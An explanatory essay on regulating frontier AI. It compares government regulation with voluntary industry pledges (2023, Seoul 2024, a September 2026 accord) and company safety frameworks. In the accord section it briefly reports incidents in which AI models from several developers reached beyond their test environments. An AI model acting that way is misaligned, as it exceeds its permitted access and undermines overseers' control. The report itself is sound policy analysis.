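# Can AI development be regulated, by governments or by the industry itself?

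## What regulation and self-regulation mean, and the incentives behind each

Governments can restrain artificial intelligence companies by passing laws, and the companies can restrain themselves by adopting their own rules. Governments and companies have tried both approaches since 2023, mainly for the small group of firms that build the most capable systems. People who agree that these systems carry risks disagree about which approach can work, and some think the restraints would do more harm than the risks they are meant to reduce.

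On 29 September 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to a bill that would have imposed government regulation by making safety reviews of new AI models mandatory. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) explains that one objection was enough to stop the bill because its sponsor had asked for unanimous consent.

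The firms with the most money at stake help decide the rules under both government regulation and self-regulation, so their incentives matter a good deal.

### The terms

Regulation means binding rules that a government sets, with a penalty for breaking them. The mildest form is disclosure, which requires a firm to report certain facts but doesn't otherwise restrict it. For example, a 1986 law requires American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public inventory. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the British government, cites a detailed study which concluded that the inventory helped improve firms' environmental performance. The public took little interest in the inventory, and its main users were regulators, who used it, for instance, to decide where to enforce.

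Testing before release goes further, because the firm must submit its product for examination before anyone can buy it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill Cruz stopped would have given a federal board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and its maker is called a frontier developer. Licensing is stricter still, because nobody may operate without a permit, which the government can take away. Under liability, the firm needs no permission but pays for the harm it causes.

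Self-regulation means rules that companies set and enforce on themselves, alone or through an industry body. The lightest form is a voluntary commitment, a public promise, often to a government, that carries no legal penalty if broken. One example is the White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). A safety framework is a more detailed document in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An industry body writes common rules for its members and may discipline those who break them.

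Companies can also bring in an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests their models or checks their safety claims. McEntaggart and colleagues report that in other industries, outside monitors tend to be more lenient when the firms they monitor pay them directly, when they compete with other monitors for the work, and when they have dealt with those firms for a long time.

Under co-regulation, private bodies write or check the rules and a government backs those rules. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) places co-regulation on a continuum from self-regulation to government regulation, and schemes do move along it. The American toy industry wrote its own safety standard in 1976, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission made it mandatory in 2012. Some governments require financial firms to join an industry scheme as a condition of their operating licence, so a firm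 that ignores the scheme can lose its right to trade.

The line between regulation and self-regulation is blurry, so McEntaggart and colleagues use a five-step scale by Ian Bartle and Peter Vass. At the top, the regulator and industry jointly run a scheme based on statute. At the bottom is "tacit" self-regulation, where no statute exists and the state does little openly. One step up is "facilitated" self-regulation, where the state openly encourages a scheme but does not back it with law. The White House accord fits there fairly well, because a president hosted and signed it and a company can abandon it without breaking the law.

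An industry body can bind only its members. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models once they are in use, lists the actors such a body cannot bind: a provider that declines to join, anyone who runs a model on their own machines, and anyone who modifies a model whose internal parameters are public. It rates self-regulation the weakest of its four scenarios. The three measures it considers blocked outright all need a trusted outside verifier, which a purely self-regulating industry does not have. Self-regulation comes out ahead on only one measure, keeping models' written reasoning open to monitoring.

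Law also has limited reach. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against expecting absolute control over all AI development, because the ability to build these systems spreads quickly to small actors that the state can hardly detect. It recommends aiming for "a modicum of order" among frontier developers.

### Two firms, careful or fast

Whether a company wants a rule depends largely on who bears the losses when something goes wrong. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers, and only their ranking matters.

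Two firms build competing AI models. Each chooses to be careful (test at length, release late) or fast, without knowing what the other will do. The firms bear the cost of any accidents in Case A, while outsiders bear it in Case B. The table shows what one firm earns, first with no rule and then with a fine of 45 on any firm that goes fast.

| One firm's choice | Its rival's choice | Case A | Case A, with fine | Case B | Case B, with fine |
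|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Fast | Careful | 80 | 35 | 80 | 35 |
| Careful | Fast | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast | Fast | 40 | −5 | 50 | 5 |

In Case A with no fine, a firm whose rival is careful earns 50 by being careful and 80 by going fast. If the rival goes fast, the firm earns 10 by being careful and 40 by going fast. Each firm therefore earns more by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast and earn 40 each, when both could have earned 50 by being careful. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all held back, but each gains by not doing so.

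If the two firms agree to be careful, each can still raise its earnings from 50 to 80 by breaking its promise, and each knows that the other can too. The agreement holds only if somebody can impose a penalty of more than 30 on a firm that cheats. An enforced rule that makes both firms careful leaves each 10 better off, so both have reason to ask for one, and they can be sincere when they do.

When reporters asked Trump on 29 September why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people," Roll Call reports. In Case A, an outstanding person at the head of one firm can choose careful, but that firm then earns 10 while its rival earns 80, so good character helps less than one might hope. Researchers have built fuller models of such races, with more firms and uncertain risks.

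In Case B, going fast is again the better choice whatever the rival does (80 against 45 if the rival is careful, 50 against 10 if the rival goes fast). But this time both firms earn more when both go fast (50 each) than when both are careful (45 each), because care costs money and the accidents it prevents would have harmed other people. A rule that forces both to be careful takes 5 from each, so each would pay up to 5 to block it.

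The harm to the outsiders is an externality, an effect of an activity on people other than those who carry it out. The standard example is smoke from a factory. According to Basu, Anthropic lays out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in a leaked prospectus for a share sale, and also warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Those risks are an externality too, because most of the people exposed to them will not own the shares.

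A fine of 45 on going fast changes the best choice in both cases to being careful, whatever the rival does. With the fine, a firm facing a careful rival earns 35 by going fast, against 50 for being careful in Case A and 45 in Case B. Facing a fast rival, it earns −5 in Case A or 5 in Case B by going fast, against 10 for being careful. If the firms believe the fine will be imposed, none of them pays it.

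The fine has to be above 30 to stop the race in Case A, though, and above 40 in Case B, so a fine of 35 would work only in Case A. It also has to be larger if some fast firms go undetected. If the government catches only half of them, a fine of 90 has the same effect as a certain fine of 45 on a firm that considers only the average penalty. Liability can also stop the race if fast firms expect to pay large enough damages, but the damages may be too small. The firms in Case A already bear the costs of their accidents, and they race anyway.

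None of this proves that a rule is a good idea. In Case B the two firms lose 10 between them under the rule, so it does net good if it spares outsiders more than 10 in harm and net damage if it spares them less. A government that has to estimate that harm can guess too high or too low, and the people best placed to know the figure often work for the firms. A rule may also bind one firm but not its rival, which gives the firm that obeys the worst result in the table, 10 against the rival's 80. Much of the opposition to AI regulation is based on one of these two objections.

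### When firms restrain themselves

The example suggests that self-regulation needs two things to work well, a market like Case A, where carelessness ends up hurting the industry, and some way to punish cheats. Experience in other industries is roughly consistent with this.

British egg production is the successful case of self-regulation in the review by McEntaggart and colleagues. Public fear of salmonella had cut sales for all producers, including those whose eggs were not contaminated. In 1998 the industry began a scheme that required vaccination of hens and regular independent audits. The scheme came to cover about 85% of British eggs, and in 2017 the food regulator declared those eggs safe for vulnerable people to eat raw or lightly cooked.

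The American nuclear industry is the case closest to AI in its stakes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up an institute that recorded each member's safety performance and discussed it privately in front of the other members, and the praise and shame raised standards. The industry was small, its members were alike, and a failure at one plant threatened all of them. Self-regulation worked alongside government regulation, as Congress had toughened the law and the federal regulator deferred to the institute's guidelines on many points.

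Self-regulation worked less well where the harm fell on other people. British pub companies faced complaints that they took advantage of the tenants who ran their pubs. The government urged the companies to regulate themselves by a deadline, gave them another chance after they missed it, and imposed a statutory code in 2016. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, but a government survey the next year found that they did not fully comply, according to the OECD.

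Four cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the wider record makes self-regulation look somewhat better than it is. The OECD drew on 23 case studies, most of which had no independent evaluation, and left out areas where self-regulation had not been effective.

Firms in a Case B market sometimes restrain themselves, often to avoid a binding rule. If each firm would give up 5 to avoid the rule, it can spend that on lobbying, or on a milder scheme of its own that makes the rule look unnecessary. The OECD finds that the threat of government regulation has frequently prompted such schemes. It reports that firms favor their own rules because these are more flexible, are often cheaper, and give firms more say over the standards and monitoring. But a scheme may have to be weak to win the industry's support, and firms that stay outside it benefit from the absence of a law without bearing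 any of the scheme's cost.

The evidence on how well the threat of legislation works is mixed. McEntaggart and colleagues cite several studies in which the possibility of legislation made self-regulation more likely or stricter. But a study of American plants under the Clean Air Act found that heavy government surveillance made firms better at keeping their own commitments, while explicit threats did not. Neither a threat nor a deadline got the pub companies to change.

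AI companies look like a mixture of the two cases. A spectacular failure by one could turn the public against all of them, which gives them a reason to want common rules. But when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computer system, that system's owner bears much of the damage. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii and a sponsor of the blocked bill, asked whether companies on their way to the biggest share offerings in history would choose regulating themselves over maximising the value of those offerings.

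### Few firms, many outsiders

The rule in Case B could fail even if it were worth far more to the public than it would cost the firms. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

The public also has a collective action problem, and it is worse than the firms'. Suppose the rule would spare 400 outsiders a total of 40 in harm. Each outsider then has 0.1 at stake, while each firm has 5. A firm will readily pay for a lobbyist, and with only two firms in the market, each can see whether the other is doing its share. An outsider would spend more than 0.1 just finding out that the bill exists. Even one who cares has reason to leave the work to the other 399, because the rule would protect everyone, including those who did nothing. So the two firms spend up to 10 to defeat a rule worth 40, and hardly anyone spends anything to defend it.

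Olson thought that large groups could organise when membership is compulsory, or when members get something that outsiders cannot have, such as insurance or a professional journal. The organised side can also be right. If the rule spared the public only 4 in harm, the lobbying would benefit society as a whole. Olson predicts an imbalance in who participates, and the OECD's cases fit that prediction. Consumer groups and other civil society bodies played only a minor role in developing, monitoring and enforcing the schemes, even though the schemes existed to address consumers' problems.

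So far the firms in Case B want no rule, but George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation, and get it, because it protects them. A government can do things an industry cannot do for itself, such as hand out subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. The industry can offer votes and money in return. One of Stigler's examples was the federal board that controlled American air routes, which had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

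Suppose that in Case B of the two-firm example, a third firm is about to enter the market and would take 10 from each of the first two. A rule requiring expensive tests would cost each of them 5 but keep the newcomer out. Each would be 5 better off with the rule than without it, so both will lobby for a rule they would otherwise have opposed. Self-regulation can also protect existing firms. The OECD warns that industry accreditation bodies may discriminate against certain businesses, and that a scheme dominated by a few firms may end up favouring those firms.

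Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation, or its absence, to serve the regulated industry's interests rather than the public's. The policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly about capture that leaves the AI industry with no rules, weak rules or lopsided ones. Industry can influence regulation without capturing it, however. British doctors, for example, help to run their own regulator, partly because few other people could set the standards for medical training.

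All of this makes it hard to tell why a company supports regulation. ABC News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that technology executives were asking for AI regulation in September 2026, while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to provide it. The executives may have been in Case A, stuck in a race they wanted someone to stop, or they may have been doing what Stigler described. They would make the same request either way, so the text of the rule they support is a better guide to their motives. A law that applies only to the largest developers is hard to explain as a barrier against small ones, but a licence that costs the same for a company of ten people as for a company of ten thousand is much easier to explain that way.

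## Company pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

The leading AI companies have made three large public pledges to governments: to the White House in 2023, to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. All three are voluntary, but they differ a good deal in how precisely the companies said what they would do and in how easily an outsider can check whether they did it.

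### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed first, in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. The three-page document contained eight commitments.

On safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to bring in outside experts to do the same. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other. On security, they promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws and to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

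The other four commitments concerned public trust. The companies would develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises covered only some models. The July 2023 text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. This covers almost every large model released since then if "current" means July 2023, but only models more powerful than everything else on the market if it means the day of each release. In September the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the signer's own best one, which made more sense for a company like Salesforce that might never lead the industry. A company could still release a capable model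 without having to report on it, as long as the model was not its best. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety document and said the model was not a frontier model.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments. Congress has passed no law to replace them, so on a natural reading they still apply.

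The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their pledges. The Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

### An audit of sixteen companies

Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, made the first attempt to check on the pledges. A year after they signed, she asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six answered. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewards for outsiders or public reporting.

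In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original document. For example, they turned one sentence, which covers support for trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and the protection of children, into four indicators. They counted only documents that each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

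Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators took 480 judgements. Two researchers made each judgement separately and had to support it with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The disagreement rate is fairly high for yes-or-no questions, and the team attributes much of it to the vagueness of the promises.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

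| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

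Weight security comes last whichever of the paper's figures is used. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but one table gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, full marks, which would make the average 23%, with ten companies at zero.

The 92% at the top of the table overstates how much the companies did, because half of them made no models that produce sound or images. Wang and colleagues gave these companies the points anyway, since they had nothing to mark. Without the four indicators on marking, the overall average drops from 53% to about 47%. On weight security, by contrast, some companies that hardly develop models at all scored zero for not describing how they protect weights. Meta, which was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, also scored zero.

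Some of the individual indicators are more informative than the averages. All 16 companies reported on their models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, by letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every kind of risk listed in the commitments. None of the 16 got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

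### How much the scores prove

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, so the 53% does not show that the companies broke half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required a company to publish anything. A company might run an excellent programme for catching employees who try to steal model weights and not disclose it, because a description would help thieves get around it.

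The need for secrecy is only a partial excuse. Each indicator on weight security was met publicly by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible without compromising security. It is also hard to see what secret a company protects by not saying whether it pays people who report flaws, yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that point.

The points that companies did get may also overstate how well they kept their promises. Wang and colleagues awarded a point for any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something elsewhere that undermined that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Because the indicators are yes-or-no, a company gets the same score for a week of red-teaming by three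 people as for six months of it by a hundred. The companies may therefore have kept more or fewer of their promises than the scores suggest.

It is harder to tell whether the pledge changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged 74% in the audit, against 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signers averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, and the researchers guess that the early signers' ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If that is right, the early signers would have scored well without signing. The audit has no scores from before July 2023 or for similar companies that never signed, so it cannot separate the effect of the pledge from existing differences between the companies.

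The lack of evidence that companies kept the pledge is a strong argument against its design. A year and a half after the first signatures, four researchers searched hundreds of documents and found no adequate evidence for nearly half of what some of the world's richest companies had promised. Several companies had meanwhile said they were complying. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, without specifying that these covered its AI systems.

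Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from this. Commitments should be precise, stating a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. They should be targeted, so that a company that builds models and one that mostly uses other companies' models don't make identical promises. A 2024 White House pledge on AI-generated sexual images did this by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties. Finally, the public should be able to verify commitments, for instance through a report from each company six months later on what it had done and changed.

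### Seoul and the Paris deadline

The next pledge improved on the first in one respect by setting a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House document. The other seven, which made the list more international, were Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Elon Musk's xAI. Wang and colleagues group the eight Seoul commitments under three aims: better risk management, more accountability, and enough transparency towards outsiders.

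Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risks below its thresholds. Taken literally, this is the strongest promise in the three pledges, although each company chose its own thresholds.

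Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they were promising something they had largely done. Naver published one the following month. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in February 2025, days before the deadline set by the Paris summit. These five might have published anyway, but the timing is hard to explain without the deadline. It is better evidence that a pledge changed company behaviour than anything in the audit of the White House commitments.

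Others were late or absent. At the time of the summit, xAI published a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that May deadline and published the final version in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, ten of them from the original 16. Mistral and Zhipu were among the signers missing from the list. The Seoul document set no consequence for missing its deadline.

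In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had made the model, then its most capable, available to the public on 25 March, and published a model card (a short document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests) about three weeks later. Critics complained that the card came too late and contained too little information. Google had called the March release experimental, and it maintained that it was keeping its public commitments.

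The Seoul text is too loose to settle who was right. It calls for companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information, but it doesn't require them to publish a model card on the day of release. Google could therefore claim to have complied, and the parliamentarians could reasonably reply that a safety report is of little use to people who have already been using the model for three weeks. No one had been appointed to decide, so the argument ended without a resolution.

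The deadline for the frameworks led to much less argument, since anyone could look up whether a company had published one by 10 February. (Whether the frameworks were any good is another matter.)

### The accord of September 2026

The Trump administration first dismantled its predecessor's AI policy, then moved partway back toward it. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its name comes from an order Trump signed the same day, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

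The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" fits on one page, with a second page for signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, and xAI had signed in Seoul.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text. The accord has four layers of "controls and audits":

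1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team. Its job is to check that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
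3. An external auditor or evaluator. This outside body independently assesses the same thing, whether the controls operate as intended.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

The words about hacking are a response to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions these incidents.

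Press reports disagree about how strong the accord's language is. Free Press Journal describes it as "mandating" the four layers, while The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes it as "asking" and "urging" companies to adopt them. Mascellino reports that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish them. In technical standards, "shall" usually marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a signer could argue that the measures are optional. But the signers also acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and committed to them regardless, so it would be awkward for any of them to argue later that they had promised nothing.

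The choice of verb may not matter much in practice, because nobody has the job of ruling on it. Mascellino points out that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and it also provides for no fine. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), which overstates what they agreed to. The companies agreed to meet regularly and set standards together, but the four layers give none of them a right to inspect another, and the text makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

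The accord is also weaker than the Seoul commitments in one way. In Seoul the companies promised to stop, at least in the extreme case. The accord's four layers commit them to finding and fixing problems, but not to holding back a model they cannot fix.

### Dates for the promises

The accord had no deadlines at first. The administration put a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of AI policy, and the task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its members met the six companies, with SpaceX, xAI's owner, taking xAI's place. That evening the White House published a list of dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

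| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

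Judging by Seoul, the dates are likely to help, but they are easier to meet than they look. A company meets the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The minimum standards are internal. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promise only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January.

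### A quick pledge or a slow law

Defenders of the accord can point to its speed. If the companies keep to the dates, all six will have outside auditors about three months after signing, whereas a single senator stopped a bill on mandatory safety reviews on the day of the signing. Speed matters more than usual with AI because a law that takes two years to pass may describe models nobody uses any more. Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods before anyone settles on one, an advantage that Wang and colleagues grant. Companies can also follow a single approach across countries with different laws.

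*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

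Critics' main complaint is that no one enforces the accord. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) adds that the accord names no auditors. Each company therefore picks its own auditor and, unless it arranges otherwise, pays for it. In other industries, this arrangement tends to make monitors lenient.

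Pledges may also do harm. Wang and colleagues warn that a company's public commitment can give the illusion of significant steps when it has changed nothing. A government misled by that illusion has less reason to legislate.

The two camps are closer than they sound, because hardly anyone argues that the accord would be worse if a law eventually backed it. The signers left open the possibility of a law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to turn the agreement into laws or regulations. People disagree about whether the accord makes that more or less likely. It could become mandatory, as the American toy standard did decades after the industry first wrote it, or it could be used to argue that no law is necessary. Those present on 29 September were also divided. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start",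 Basu reports, while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated the job as done and announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Measuring the accord against the audit

The audit's recommendations were written for exactly this kind of document, and the accord meets them unevenly.

The later pledge's main strength is precision. The 2023 commitments included protecting children and advancing privacy, and two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a company had done so. It is much easier to establish whether a company has an external auditor on 31 December. The pledge is weaker on what the auditor must examine. Both the internal team and the outside auditor assess whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company's only control against hacking is a filter that looks for ten suspicious commands.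 If the filter reliably catches all ten, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended, even if a model could break into a hospital's computers with an eleventh. The minimum standards due in January could close this gap, but only if the companies set demanding ones for themselves.

The accord improves on the 2023 pledges by applying to companies that train and deploy frontier models. This leaves out firms like Salesforce and Adobe, for which some of the old promises made little sense. But its commitments are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI, which sells models. Nvidia probably influences AI safety most through its choice of customers, which the accord's four layers do not cover. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 and in Seoul, and had two of the six highest scores in the audit, but neither signed the accord. No Chinese developer signed it either,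 although Zhipu had signed in Seoul.

The accord falls short on verification, where it is arguably weaker than the 2023 document. That document required companies to publish reports on their models, and they did comparatively well on this commitment, averaging 64%. Under the accord's four layers, the auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and no one is required to show them to the public or the government. The exception is the roadmap due on 31 December, which the companies have agreed to announce.

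A researcher who repeated the audit in February 2027 could probably find out whether each of the six companies had a safety team, an auditor and a board committee, but would have to rely on the company to disclose whether the auditor had found anything wrong.

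## The safety rules companies write for themselves

Under the September accord, an auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as the company intends. The largest developers set out most of those intentions in their safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

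All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks, as they are free to do. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer propose a change and the board approves it. The test of a framework is therefore whether the company keeps its promises when they become hard to keep.

### From a dangerous ability to a decision

A framework starts with a list of abilities that would make a model dangerous. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's first version covered mostly the same areas and added autonomy, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. For each ability, the company sets a threshold, tests its models against it, and decides what safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold.

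Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, sets two weapons thresholds, and the lower one is typical of the safety rules companies write for themselves. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The policy then requires Anthropic to block dangerous requests with filters, limit who may use the model without them, reward outsiders who find a way past them, and tighten security for the model's weights.

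The tests have to bring out everything the model can do, because a poorly prompted model can look safer than it is. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one round of testing had finished three days late. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. Anthropic (2026) still lists both lapses on its public page about the policy, along with its judgement that they posed minimal risk.

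Finally, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves whether the safeguards are good enough on the models they want to sell. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and then inform the board. At OpenAI, a group of staff advises, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind releases a model widely only after an internal body has approved a written argument for its safety, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents.

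These rules have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the weapons protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. But eight days earlier it had narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier instead of just before the model had to meet the standard.

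Other thresholds are much harder to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. Suppose developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic must then judge whether AI plausibly caused the doubling, or whether the company merely hired more people and bought more chips.

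In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out that an earlier version of this threshold had been crossed took more subjective judgements than it would like. It has revised the definition twice since then. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster but overall progress doesn't speed up because something else is limiting it.

### What the companies promised about stopping

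In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part of its safety policy.

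OpenAI's first framework graded each model's risk after safeguards. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high", and would not further develop one that still scored "critical". Google DeepMind's promise was looser from the start. If a model came close to a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps, such as more precise testing.

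Over the next two years, all three added a clause about their rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because protecting one company's models does little for society if its rivals don't protect theirs.

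OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, came with the most conditions. The company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The same version still requires OpenAI to halt development at the critical level until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

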